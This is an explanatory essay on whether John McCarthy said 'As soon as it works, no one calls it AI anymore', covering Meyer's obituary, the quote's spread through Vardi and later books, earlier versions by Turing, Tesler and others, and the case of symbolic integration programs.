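# "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore": whether John McCarthy said it, and whether it is true

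## What the saying claims and why it is linked to McCarthy

"As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" is a saying about artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do what takes intelligence in people. It means that people count a problem as AI only until someone solves it. The solution then gets an ordinary name such as "algorithm", and people forget where it came from. Writers usually credit the line to John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named the field. However, the attribution is late and rests on a single witness, and other people had made much the same remark decades before.

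### The man who named the field

In 1955, McCarthy, a mathematician by training, was an assistant professor at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. He led the writing of a funding proposal for a summer workshop there, working with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. McCarthy recalled naming the workshop: "I had to call it something, so I called it 'Artificial Intelligence'." His Stanford colleague Nils Nilsson quotes the remark in the memoir *John McCarthy* (2012).

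In 1958 he began work on Lisp, a programming language for handling symbols and lists, which soon became the usual language of AI research. He moved to Stanford in 1962, founded and led the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and died on 24 October 2011, aged 84. *Professor John McCarthy* (2011), an obituary from Stanford's Department of Computer Science, traces the foundations of speech recognition, robotics, graphical user interfaces and computer typesetting to that laboratory. Few people who print a page today think of it as AI, though it is not clear that typesetting ever was AI, even when AI researchers did it.

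McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, described their goal in two ways that bear on the saying. They wanted machines to solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", a description that no longer fits a problem once a machine solves it. They also described the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. That description still fits after a machine succeeds, because a student who is good at calculus is still clever even though computers can do calculus too. Whether dropping the name "AI" looks natural or unfair depends partly on which description a person has in mind.

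### Why credit mattered

The source for the attribution is the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, who took McCarthy's Lisp course at Stanford. In an obituary titled *John McCarthy*, Meyer (2011) used the saying to defend AI against the charge that its researchers had promised too much.

The charge had some basis. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years. In 1968 McCarthy bet the chess player David Levy that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and lost. Meyer thinks that the worst promises came from people like Simon, and that McCarthy merely got the date wrong.

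The best-known statement of the charge came from Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI grants. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, to review the field, and he spent two months doing so. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists. Lighthill found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had once promised. Governments had spent enormous sums on machine translation with very little result, and the best chess programs played like decent club amateurs. His general explanation was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program may have to examine grows explosively as its body of knowledge gets larger,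 so methods that do well on toy problems fail on real ones. Respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might have an all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s.

According to the overview that now accompanies the survey, British academics and the council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. An *AI winter* is a period like this, when funding for AI research falls and the field's reputation declines. Histories usually list two, one starting in the mid-1970s and another in the late 1980s.

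Lighthill also made a forecast that explains, better than the complaints do, why researchers cared what people called their work. He expected that over the next twenty-five years the successful parts of AI would become more closely tied to the fields that used them, such as control engineering or psychology. The general-purpose work in the middle, which he called "building robots", would lose prestige and then money. Eventually AI would stop being a single subject. Lighthill thought this was just how good research develops. But if every success leaves the field and takes a new name while the failures stay behind, a committee that looks up "artificial intelligence" to see what its money has bought will find mostly failures.

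McCarthy debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London in June 1973, for BBC television, and also wrote a reply. In that reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he granted that AI had been "only moderately successful" and wished that some of his colleagues would state their hopes more guardedly. He called AI's practical contributions significant but "mostly peripheral" to its central ideas. Parts of Lisp had spread to other programming languages, and the earliest proposals for time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once, had come from people with AI in mind. But he wrote that these ideas "don't have a specifically AI character". He wanted AI to get credit for producing them but didn't mind if nobody called them AI.

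### Three claims in one sentence

That position is consistent only because the saying can carry three separate claims:

1. **The naming claim.** Once a technique works, people stop calling it AI.
2. **The intelligence claim.** Once a machine has mastered a task, people stop thinking that the task needs intelligence.
3. **The credit claim.** As a result, AI as a field gets no credit for its successes.

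The sentence literally states only the naming claim. Meyer needed the credit claim because he was answering people who thought AI had delivered little. People mostly use the intelligence claim when they argue about how clever machines are.

Two common terms overlap with these claims. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task or technique as AI, or as needing intelligence, once machines can do it, so it covers both the naming claim and the intelligence claim. *Moving the goalposts* means changing the test for success after somebody has met it, so the accusation requires that there was a test. A critic moves the goalposts by saying that a machine which beats a chess champion would be intelligent, watching one do it, and then asking for poetry instead. Calling a search routine "an algorithm" isn't moving the goalposts, because nobody had set a test for what to call it.

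Cases where one of the claims holds and another fails are easy to find. Meyer's own example is garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that a running program no longer needs, which McCarthy invented in 1959 for Lisp. Meyer says it was once advanced AI and is now "just an algorithm" that stops a smartphone from freezing. If so, the name changed, but nobody's view of intelligence did, since tidying computer memory was never something people did with their minds.

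The opposite can happen with chess, where people may think less of the task but still call the programs AI. Someone who watches a program beat a champion may well conclude that chess was only ever calculation, yet universities still teach chess programs in their AI courses.

Whether AI gets credit for a technique doesn't depend only on whether the technique works or is still called AI. Lighthill acknowledged "a great deal of spin-off" from AI into the software industry, and gave as his example the list-processing languages, such as Lisp. He credited AI with these even though programmers well outside the field were by then using them as ordinary tools. He still counted the machine reading of printed characters as AI and reported good progress in it, but he gave the field little credit because the work had turned out surprisingly hard and conventional engineering was doing as well or better.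 So AI can miss out on credit without any change of name. To establish the credit claim, one has to show both that AI didn't get the credit and that the new name was the reason.

### From SAINT to computer algebra

The history of symbolic integration shows how some of the claims can hold without the others. Integrating an expression means finding a formula whose derivative is that expression. Differentiation follows fixed rules, but integration, as first-year students learn it, involves a good deal of guessing, because they have to spot which substitution will turn an awkward expression into a familiar one. It therefore looked like a fair test for a thinking machine. Slagle (1961), in *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*, presented a program called SAINT (Symbolic Automatic Integrator), which he wrote as a doctoral student of Minsky's at the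 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Patrick Winston, who taught AI at MIT for many years, explained in a 2010 class how SAINT worked (*Lecture 2*). The program stored a short table of integrals and had two kinds of move for reducing a problem to easier ones. Safe moves, such as taking a constant outside the integral or splitting a sum into its parts, always help. Heuristic moves, such as a trigonometric substitution, often help but not always. SAINT made every safe move it could, then checked the table. If the problem was still unsolved, it picked the simplest-looking unsolved piece and tried a heuristic move on that.

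Winston's example was the integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2). No safe move gets anywhere with it. The heuristic substitution x = sin y turns it into the integral of sin⁴y/cos⁴y, which the program can rewrite either as tan⁴y or as 1/cot⁴y. It prefers tan⁴y, which has fewer functions nested inside one another. Substituting z = tan y gives z⁴/(1 + z²). Now a safe move applies, polynomial division, and the result is z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²). The first two terms are in the table and one more substitution deals with the third. Back in terms of x, the answer is

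x³/(3(1 − x²)^(3/2)) − x/√(1 − x²) + arcsin x, plus a constant.

Just before finishing, the real program switched to the 1/cot⁴y version, which looked simpler at that point, and then returned to its earlier path. SAINT often abandoned one path and tried another during its search.

SAINT solved 84 of the 86 problems that Slagle set it, in an average of 2.4 minutes. Those figures come from Joel Moses, another student of Minsky's, who wrote its successor, SIN. Moses (1967), in *Symbolic Integration*, aimed for a program that worked like an expert, whereas SAINT had worked like a freshman. SIN analyzed the form of a problem, usually chose a method quickly, and went almost directly to the answer. It solved all 86 problems, often over a hundred times faster than SAINT, though Moses noted that under equal conditions it would be only about three times faster. The thesis already had two audiences.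 Moses wrote in the introduction that readers who cared only about algebraic manipulation could skip the chapter comparing SIN's design with SAINT's, and that readers interested in AI might prefer to skip the later chapters.

Around the end of the 1960s, the mathematician Robert Risch published, in outline, a procedure that takes an expression built from the standard functions and either finds its integral or proves that no formula of that kind exists. Programmers needed years to implement it, but in principle it removed the need to guess. Slides from an MIT course describe the sequence as a change in the character of the problem, from extensive search in SAINT, to a first guess that was nearly always right in SIN, to an algorithm with a guarantee.

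The researchers' focus also changed. Fateman (1992), in *Frontiers for Computer Algebra in AI*, recalled that they built the early systems partly because mathematical reasoning seemed a good place to demonstrate artificial intelligence, but that in the 1970s and 1980s they turned away from AI towards algorithms, programming languages and user interfaces. They had their own professional committee from 1965, conference from 1966 and journal from 1985. Corless, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975*, a history by people in the field, admit that its members still can't agree on what to call it. The candidates include "computer algebra", "symbolic computation" and "symbolic and algebraic manipulation", but not "artificial intelligence". O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to a mailing list about the saying's origins, gives the same example, writing that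 researchers made such progress that the subject was "reclassified" as part of algorithm design.

This supports the naming claim well, with a couple of complications. Only some of computer algebra was ever AI. Programs for differentiation date from 1953, two years before McCarthy's proposal gave AI its name, and much of the later work came from people who just wanted their algebra done. The builders also set up on their own before they had succeeded, since their committee is older than both SIN and Risch's procedure. The part that left AI was the part that worked. Fateman wrote in 1992 because the larger ambition of the 1960s, a machine that could reason about mathematics in general, was still unmet, and he wanted AI and computer algebra to take it up again together.

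Winston told a story that supports the claim about intelligence. A student told him that computers could not be intelligent, so Winston showed him a couple of examples of SAINT, the integration program, at work. The student conceded that computers might be intelligent, since he was learning integration himself and didn't always find it easy. Winston then made what he called a "fatal mistake" and spent an hour explaining how the program worked. The student decided it wasn't intelligent after all, because it did integration the same way he did. This is only one anecdote, polished for lectures, but in it the student stopped considering the program intelligent after he learned how it worked, not when he saw that it worked. SAINT kept the AI label throughout, and Winston was still teaching it as a one-lecture introduction to AI half a century after Slagle wrote it.

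Integration is the weakest evidence for the claim that AI loses credit. Lighthill mentioned "very effective" programs for algebra and analysis as something computers could already do, then placed AI's mathematical aims "well beyond these". To a funding council, that would look like lost credit. Specialists have been more generous. Corless and his co-authors count AI among the inspirations for their subject and include SAINT and SIN in its history.

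## The evidence that McCarthy said it

Meyer is the only person so far to report hearing McCarthy say it. In his obituary of McCarthy, he put the saying in quotation marks and introduced it as "a phenomenon that I heard John McCarthy himself describe", but he gave no date, place or occasion.

The obituary is easier to date than the remark. Meyer was writing on 30 October 2011, six days after McCarthy died, because he mentions that Mozart's *Don Giovanni* premiered on 29 October 1787, "exactly 224 years ago yesterday". He published the obituary first on his blog at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, and then on his own site on 7 November.

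Meyer recalls a group at the Stanford laboratory reading a paper by Minsky page by page as it came off the printer. The paper is from June 1974, so Meyer was there at about that time. He may have heard the remark then and recalled it some 37 years later, or he may have heard it much later.

Memories that old can be wrong even when the witness is honest and was in the room, as McCarthy found. He traced his interest in intelligent machines to a symposium on the brain and behavior that he attended in September 1948, and he had always supposed that the speakers discussed the subject. In *My Philosophy of Research in Artificial Intelligence*, his notes for a Kyoto Prize lecture, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he had recently looked at the proceedings and found no such discussion. Meyer had less to remember, only one short, pointed sentence.

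Meyer had chances to hear McCarthy say it. He took McCarthy's course, and he describes seminars where everyone was free to argue. He also tells two stories about McCarthy in some detail. In one, Meyer interrupts a lecture with a beginner's question, the older students gasp, and McCarthy smiles and explains the answer. In the other, McCarthy replies to a question from the computer scientist Tony Hoare by calling up a guitarist to perform a song prepared in advance. Meyer describes the occasion for everything else he reports McCarthy telling him, but not for the saying.

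### Was garbage collection ever AI?

Meyer's main example was garbage collection, which he called "once advanced artificial intelligence". He gave it after the end of the McCarthy quotation, so it may not have come from McCarthy.

Lisp needs garbage collection because its programs build lists as they run, and nobody can tell in advance how much memory the lists will take. McCarthy wanted a language like this for AI. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he recalled setting out in 1958 to write a program for differentiation. The natural way to write it used procedures that call themselves, which Fortran did not allow, so he decided he needed a new language.

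So garbage collection came out of AI research, but that doesn't make it AI, and McCarthy seems not to have thought it was. In the Kyoto notes, he described his AI research as using mathematical logic to formalize common sense, and put Lisp and time-sharing under "my other work". *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), a set of questions and answers for the general reader, lists a dozen branches of the field, including search, planning and pattern recognition, but none that involves managing memory.

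Garbage collection was a tool that an AI researcher built so that he and others could write AI programs. Meyer made a safer claim two sentences earlier, that garbage collection can "directly be traced to work in AI". That is true, and it supports his case that AI deserves credit. But garbage collection isn't something people stopped calling AI once it worked, and computer algebra would have been a better choice. This barely weakens his testimony, since a person can remember a sentence correctly and still choose a bad example of it.

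### How one report became many citations

A tribute to McCarthy by the computer scientist Tom Crick, dated 30 November 2011, shares a good deal of wording with Meyer's obituary. Both praise McCarthy's contributions for "their diversity, their depth, and how they span both theory and practice", and remark that he came "remarkably close to denotational semantics", a mathematical way of defining what programs mean. Crick also quotes the saying and adds that McCarthy was answering the "over-promises" of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

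Meyer discusses the over-promising and the AI winter of those years just before he quotes McCarthy, but he never says that McCarthy was responding to them. Most likely, somebody mistakenly connected Meyer's neighboring sentences. Crick's tribute recommends recordings of an event in March 2012, so he must have edited it after its stated date, and he may have added the quotation then. This evidence is too weak to date the remark to the late 1970s or early 1980s.

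The most important repetition of the saying was by Moshe Vardi, the editor of the ACM's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, in his January 2012 editorial, "Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future". dblp's *Communications of the ACM, Volume 55* lists the editorial on page 5, a column by Meyer and a colleague on page 14, and an obituary of McCarthy on page 28. Meyer therefore wrote for Vardi's magazine, and the ACM also hosted the blog where Meyer's obituary of McCarthy had appeared two months before. Meyer is by far the most likely source.

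The wording soon began to change. In *From Syntax to Semantics for AI*, a letter answering Vardi's editorial, Schaefer (2012) quoted McCarthy as saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI," without the final "anymore." Schaefer thought that McCarthy had said it because AI was "nothing but logic." Meyer had quoted the saying to defend the field, but within five months Schaefer was using it to argue that AI would not soon replace human reasoning.

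O'Toole found that three writers later took the saying from Vardi for well-known books: the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Wikipedia's *AI effect* cites Vardi and Bostrom for the saying, but the two references are not independent, because Bostrom's source is Vardi.

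The repetition of the line by an editor, three authors and an encyclopedia does little to show that McCarthy said it, because the references would look the same if Meyer had misremembered. Vardi could still have read the obituary and liked the line, and the three authors would still have found it in Vardi. The books deserve no weight as evidence, but Vardi's editorial may deserve a little, because an editor who knew the field might have left out a line that sounded nothing like McCarthy.

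A second person who heard McCarthy say it, or a document from before his death, would strengthen the case. O'Toole, who investigates the origins of quotations, thought 2012 "a rather late date" and kept looking. In June 2024 he reported that the earliest attribution he could find was Meyer's, and asked for an earlier one. Nobody seems to have found one. By February 2026 Wikipedia cited O'Toole's investigation for the history of the idea, but still had no source older than Vardi for McCarthy's words.

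O'Toole pointed out that the idea is hard to trace because people can express it in many ways. A search for "no one calls it AI" would miss any interview in which McCarthy made the same point in other words.

### What McCarthy said elsewhere

McCarthy liked one-liners and kept a web page of ones he had written. In 2015 the website KGB Report published 34 of his sayings, and this one is not among them. That is only weak evidence against it, because nearly all of the 34 are about politics, morals and human folly, and just one is about computers. In another of the sayings, McCarthy wrote that with "no more than six levels of misquotation" you can make any statement say whatever you wish. That warning is relevant here, because the line may have passed from Meyer to Vardi to Schaefer.

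The questions and answers of 2007 are more telling, because in them McCarthy still called things AI after they worked. He wrote that a program that relies only on well-understood mechanisms can perform very impressively, and that people should consider it "somewhat intelligent". He listed speech recognition as an application of AI, and gave the example of a system United Airlines already used to give callers flight information. He also said there was "some AI" in chess programs that anyone could buy for a few hundred dollars.

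This is consistent with the saying, which is about what other people do. McCarthy might well have thought that working programs deserved the name and complained that everyone else stopped using it for them. Oddly, he didn't make that complaint when he had a good opportunity, in answering a question about whether some people think AI is a bad idea. He listed several kinds of critics: philosophers who think AI impossible or incoherent, a computer scientist who thinks it immoral, people who conclude from its failure to reach human level that it never will, and investors whose companies went bankrupt. He did not mention anyone who forgets AI's successes.

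"Calling it AI was the right decision," McCarthy wrote in the Kyoto notes. He accepted that the name "draws critical fire" when results fall short of human intelligence, but thought the criticism was worth tolerating because the name kept some researchers' attention on the long-term goal and gave people a standard for judging the work. The saying is also about the name, but it makes a different complaint, that AI's successes stop being called AI.

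McCarthy's example of people dropping the name "AI" was IBM, a story he told at least three times. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with John McCarthy* (1989), he recalled that IBM hired a young physicist, Herbert Gelernter, in 1956 to write a program that proved theorems in geometry, with McCarthy as a consultant. The program was ready in 1959. That year, McCarthy said, there was a "purge" of AI at IBM, and the company did no official AI work again until 1983.

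IBM gave up on AI in the same year that its AI program worked, but McCarthy didn't attribute this to the program's success. He thought IBM was worried about its image, because machines as smart as people might frighten customers, and he also blamed a philosopher there who believed that AI could never work. In the Computer History Museum interview he spoke of "actual hostility" and again blamed IBM's sales concerns. In the Kyoto notes he wrote that the company had declared its work to be "just doing symbolic computation", after which progress "quickly petered out". As McCarthy told it in 1988, IBM's work lost the name AI before it stalled, whereas the saying is about techniques that lose the name once they work.

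His complaints about his colleagues fit the saying even less well. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, admitted "dissatisfaction with the lack of ambition displayed by most of my fellow AI researchers". Since the 1970s, he wrote, most of them had been applying AI techniques to particular problems instead of aiming at human-level intelligence. He agreed that many of the resulting programs were useful and interesting, and he still called the work AI research. McCarthy (1989), in *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, a later draft of the Kyoto lecture, similarly wrote that the field had had "some useful success" but that its ultimate goal was "probably far off".

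### His verdict on Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Meyer used computer chess as his second example and thought that Deep Blue had "eventually proved [McCarthy] right" about his old bet with David Levy. But McCarthy did not see the match as a triumph of AI, according to a *Wired* obituary that Sill (2011) forwarded to a mailing list in *John McCarthy — Father of AI and Lisp — Dies at 84*.

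McCarthy was reluctant to celebrate when a machine did what he had bet on, which seems at odds with the complaint attributed to him that nobody calls AI by its name once it works. His reasons make the two easier to reconcile. He liked to repeat a remark by the Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study inheritance. In the questions and answers, McCarthy compared computer chess to a genetics in which everyone had taken to breeding flies for racing. Chess programs played at grandmaster level by "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and to beat a world champion that way a machine had to examine 200 million positions a second, far more than people need. McCarthy took this to mean that the programmers did not yet understand how people choose which moves to think about, which he had wanted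 chess to teach them.

In his 2006 paper McCarthy gave a second reason. Deep Blue's programming language could not express the fact that Deep Blue was a chess program that considered many more irrelevant moves than a person would, so the program could not draw conclusions from that fact. He noted that its designers had seen no need for it to do so.

McCarthy held this standard long before Deep Blue's victory. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989), a text in his computer files written eight years earlier, carries the heading "Chess as the drosophila of AI", and his research had centered on common sense and reasoning about one's own knowledge for decades. He said that Deep Blue contained little AI, not that it contained none, and that chess had taught the field less than it should have. Someone could hold that view of how the machine worked and still think that the public is too quick to write off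 AI's successes. According to Wikipedia, which cites Vardi, McCarthy objected to the AI effect in general but didn't think Deep Blue was a good example of it.

It does mean that McCarthy would have been unlikely to choose either of Meyer's examples. Presumably Meyer remembered the sentence and supplied the examples himself.

### Whether he said it, in what words, and whether he was first

McCarthy probably did say something like this. Meyer knew him, could have heard him say it, and made the claim under his own name to an audience of computer scientists, some of whom must have known McCarthy better. Nothing in McCarthy's writings rules it out. But the line helped Meyer defend AI's record, and nobody has backed up his claim.

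Similar sayings had been in print since 1971, which is evidence both for and against McCarthy having said it. If people in AI were always making this joke, it would be surprising for McCarthy never to have made it in all his years of teaching. But Meyer could also more easily have heard it from somebody else and remembered it as McCarthy's, since people tend to attribute other people's lines to someone famous.

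The exact words are much less certain. People often repeat the point of a remark but change the wording. One of McCarthy's better-known jokes exists in two versions. Crick quotes him as saying, "Everything will be OK even if people don't take my advice." In the KGB Report selection, he defines an extreme optimist as someone who expects humanity to survive "even if it doesn't take his advice". Perhaps McCarthy told it both ways. But without a recording or text of the AI remark, Meyer's quotation is evidence only of how he remembered it.

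McCarthy was almost certainly not the first to have the idea. If Meyer heard the remark at Stanford in about 1974, a version credited to the AI researcher Bertram Raphael had already been in print for three years. McCarthy could have been saying it for years before Meyer arrived, but there is no evidence of that. This wording may well be McCarthy's or Meyer's, since O'Toole found no earlier example of it.

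Some people also credit McCarthy with the term "AI effect". According to Wikipedia, the historian Edward Geist did so in a 2016 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, five years after McCarthy died. This claim needs separate evidence, because the saying doesn't contain the term and Meyer never mentions it. The software company Stottler Henke was using "the AI effect" in an online glossary by 2008, and the passage Wikipedia quotes from it doesn't mention McCarthy. There is little reason to believe that he invented the term unless somebody finds him using it.

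McCarthy's advice for settling questions like these was to interview the participants and look for documents from the time. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he criticized historians of AI for doing neither. His model was Herbert Stoyan, a historian of Lisp, who wrote to everyone involved in the early work, collected every document that people would copy for him, and checked what they told him against what they had written at the time. McCarthy thought Stoyan came to know more about Lisp's early history than any of the people who had made it.

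To trace the saying, the first step would be to ask Meyer where he heard it, and the second would be to search McCarthy's papers. The Stanford University Libraries catalogue entry for the *John McCarthy papers, 1951-2008* lists 45 linear feet (about 14 meters) of material and five gigabytes of files. The collection includes letters, memos and course materials, where a remark from a lecture might survive. O'Toole's list of early versions includes nothing from these papers, and much of the collection may never have been searched for the saying. McCarthy's correspondence with Donald Michie, the British AI researcher who put Raphael's version into print in 1971, would be a good place to start.

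## Older and related sayings, from Turing to Tesler

The oldest version on O'Toole's list is the one Donald Michie printed in 1971, but Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, had much the same thought by 1948. Many people have expressed it since, and they disagree about why a machine's achievement stops counting as intelligence. Some say it stops once people understand how the machine does it. Others say it stops once a machine has done it at all, or once it has become a solved problem or a useful product. McCarthy's line belongs with the last of these, because his condition is that "it works".

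### Once people understand it

Turing made the point in "Intelligent Machinery", a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence" (quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*). Two people could therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them had found out its rules. The report also described an early form of the Turing test, in which a weak chess player tries to tell whether the opponent is choosing their own moves or following written instructions, which the player must not see if the test is to work.

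Hardly anyone could have picked up the idea from that report at the time, because it remained unpublished in Turing's lifetime, according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*. But he repeated it in a BBC radio discussion in 1952. He said that once we can see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain, we no longer regard it as thinking but as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work". He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as whichever mental processes we don't understand. He was talking about brains as well as machines, so on his account people would also be less impressed by a human achievement if somebody explained it thoroughly enough.

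Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published a similar idea in 1966, in his paper on ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's own sentences into questions. He wrote that when somebody explains such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum welcomed this reaction and wanted readers to have it to ELIZA, because he thought people were far too impressed by the program.

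Marvin Minsky was less sympathetic to this reaction. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he wrote that most people believe creativity is a gift nobody can explain and that anything a machine does can be explained, so they conclude that no machine could be creative. He thought the belief about creativity was a superstition.

Yet the same essay contains a good reason to think less of a task after a program does it. Slagle's integration program, SAINT, got an A on an MIT calculus exam using only about a hundred "facts", but researchers took until about 1970 to build a robot that could stack children's blocks. Minsky concluded that much expert thinking is simpler than what a child does at play. Being less impressed by calculus after reading this therefore reflects a better understanding of calculus, not just a bias against computers.

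By the 1980s this had become a one-liner. O'Toole found an unattributed version from September 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI", and a nearly identical one from 1985. In May 1983 Beau Sheil, a researcher at Xerox, wrote that if you know what you're doing, "or if you find out", then "it isn't AI anymore". Sheil's "you" seems to be the programmer, whereas Turing and Weizenbaum had described an onlooker who learns how something works. On that reading, AI is programming that people do before they know how to do it. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks described the onlooker's reaction again, telling *Wired* that whenever researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people dismiss it as computation.

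### Once a machine has done it

In her 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking". The critics she described didn't need to know how the program worked to make this objection.

The best-known remark of this kind came from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and it is usually misquoted. Its first known appearance in print was in Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter called it Tesler's Theorem and gave it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In *CV*, a page listing his adages and coinages, Tesler dated the remark to about 1970 and wrote that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet."

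Tesler's memory is the only evidence for the date of his remark, just as Meyer's memory is the only evidence that McCarthy made his. The earliest work Tesler cites for the theorem is Hofstadter's book, which came out about nine years after he says he made the remark. He does seem to have been careful about such claims. On the same page, he notes that people credit him with the term "friendly user interface", but adds that he has seen evidence that "user-friendly" was used earlier.

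Hofstadter's own explanation also supports the correction. He introduced the theorem by saying that once somebody programs a mental function, people soon stop considering it an essential part of "real thinking". Because this claim is about thinking, it fits "intelligence" better than "AI".

The two wordings make different claims. The misquotation defines AI, the field of research, as whatever its researchers haven't managed yet. Tesler was talking about people's pride in being human. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they have to say that whatever a machine can do isn't intelligence. He added that they treat animals the same way, which would be irrelevant to a definition of AI research.

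The misquotation is therefore close to the naming claim, while Tesler's own wording makes the intelligence claim, so evidence for one claim may not support the other. Tesler was also reporting a view he found silly. People who quote the theorem as a definition of AI miss this, though the misquotation makes it an easy mistake.

O'Toole found that in 2017 Garry Kasparov credited Tesler in print with the corrected version, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

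Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning human pride. In *The Current State Of AI*, an article from early 1983, he considered defining AI as a technology, which usually means getting machines to do what only humans have done before. He pointed out that as soon as a computer does something, it is no longer uniquely human, "and thus no longer AI". This follows from the definition, even if nobody is vain or forgetful. The description in the Dartmouth proposal, "kinds of problems now reserved for humans", has the same defect.

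Schank wanted a definition under which people would always recognize AI software as AI, and he proposed that such software must learn. "An AI program that doesn't learn is no AI program at all," he wrote. He gave the example of a story-understanding program that seems sophisticated but stops being convincing when it reads the same story three times without getting bored or even noticing the repetition. He admitted that his definition would disqualify most people working in the field.

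Later that year, Alan Bundy of the University of Edinburgh replied in the same magazine with *The Nature of AI* (Bundy, 1983). He agreed that defining AI by novelty "leads to a shifting definition of AI", but credited Schank with noticing this and withdrawing the idea. Under that definition, AI stops being AI when it succeeds. Bundy objected mainly to the definition by learning, and asked what people should call most past work if it wasn't AI. He could make sense of Schank's demand only as part of a plan to build a complete artificial person, who would also have to sing and dance. On that definition, AI "will not exist until it is achieved", so partial success would not count.

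Bundy instead defined mainstream AI as the study of computational techniques "which have the potential for exhibiting intelligent behavior". He compared it to applied mathematics, which remains part of mathematics even though physicists and engineers use it. On this view, a technique can remain AI after a company starts selling it. But the definition still depends on the word "intelligent", so if Tesler was right that people narrow their idea of intelligence whenever machines catch up, its meaning will shift too.

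### Once it is solved or useful

According to a 1971 remark that Michie credited to Bertram Raphael, AI is just a label for all the things that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". This could be a joke, but it can also be read as a serious description of a research field. Solved problems leave the field because they no longer need research, which isn't unfair to AI. Because of the word "properly", a problem that programs solve only clumsily still counts as AI. That fits symbolic integration fairly well, since SAINT, which guessed its way to most answers, was considered AI, while Risch's procedure, which doesn't have to guess, was considered mathematics.

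Later versions put more stress on usefulness. An anonymous writer wrote "If it's useful, it isn't AI" in May 1982, and the line appeared again in September 1984. In April 1985 Schank and Larry Hunter wrote that when somebody turns an AI idea into a useful system, "in some sense it isn't AI anymore". That June Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist who campaigned against relying on AI in military decisions, said that problems, once thoroughly solved, are "not AI anymore but just another computer program". Nick Bostrom told CNN in 2006 that people stop labeling something AI once it becomes useful enough and common enough. Because his version also requires it to be common, a useful program that only a few specialists run might keep the label for years.

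Schank had a practical reason for his qualifier "in some sense". *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) transcribes a 1984 conference panel on which he discussed the educational software company he had started. He said that some of the company's ideas about teaching reading came from AI research, but that the programs themselves contained no AI. The more AI people learned about making products, he said, the more they realized that their products looked "less and less like AI". He thought this was fine, so long as some people went on doing the science. If he was right about his software, anyone who declined to call it AI was describing it correctly.

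### A complaint and a joke in the same words

O'Toole's list includes "If it works, it isn't AI," attributed to an anonymous source in 1984 and to Edward Feigenbaum in 1988. People have used the line both to complain that AI produces things that work and then loses the credit for them, and to joke that AI never works.

Both readings are possible because "If it works, it isn't AI" is logically equivalent to "If it's AI, it doesn't work". Both statements rule out a working program that counts as AI, but the first makes people think of successes that are no longer called AI, while the second makes them think of failures.

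The joke appears in a 1987 press clipping in the CIA's online reading room, though the clipping is not evidence of what the CIA thought of AI. *The Divided Mind of…* (Beers, 1987) profiles Silicon Valley researchers who were uneasy about working for the military, including one who had helped build a computer system for the CIA. It describes expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and says such work was still so experimental that computer scientists had a joke about it: "If it works, it's not AI." Beers added that the Defense Department had spent too much on AI to find the joke funny. The department was then partway through a five-year, $600 million program to build "intelligent" weapons.

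Feigenbaum probably meant it as a complaint, though the date and the attribution don't settle what he meant. He had helped found two of the leading expert-system companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, so he had little reason to tell people that AI didn't work.

At least one writer combined the two meanings, saying both that AI successes were rare and that people stopped calling them AI. Eve Phillips (1999), whom some references wrongly call "Everard", studied the AI companies of the 1980s through press reports and more than twenty interviews for her MIT master's thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*. She wrote that the industry had so many more failures than successes that participants said they would no longer call even a successful program artificial intelligence.

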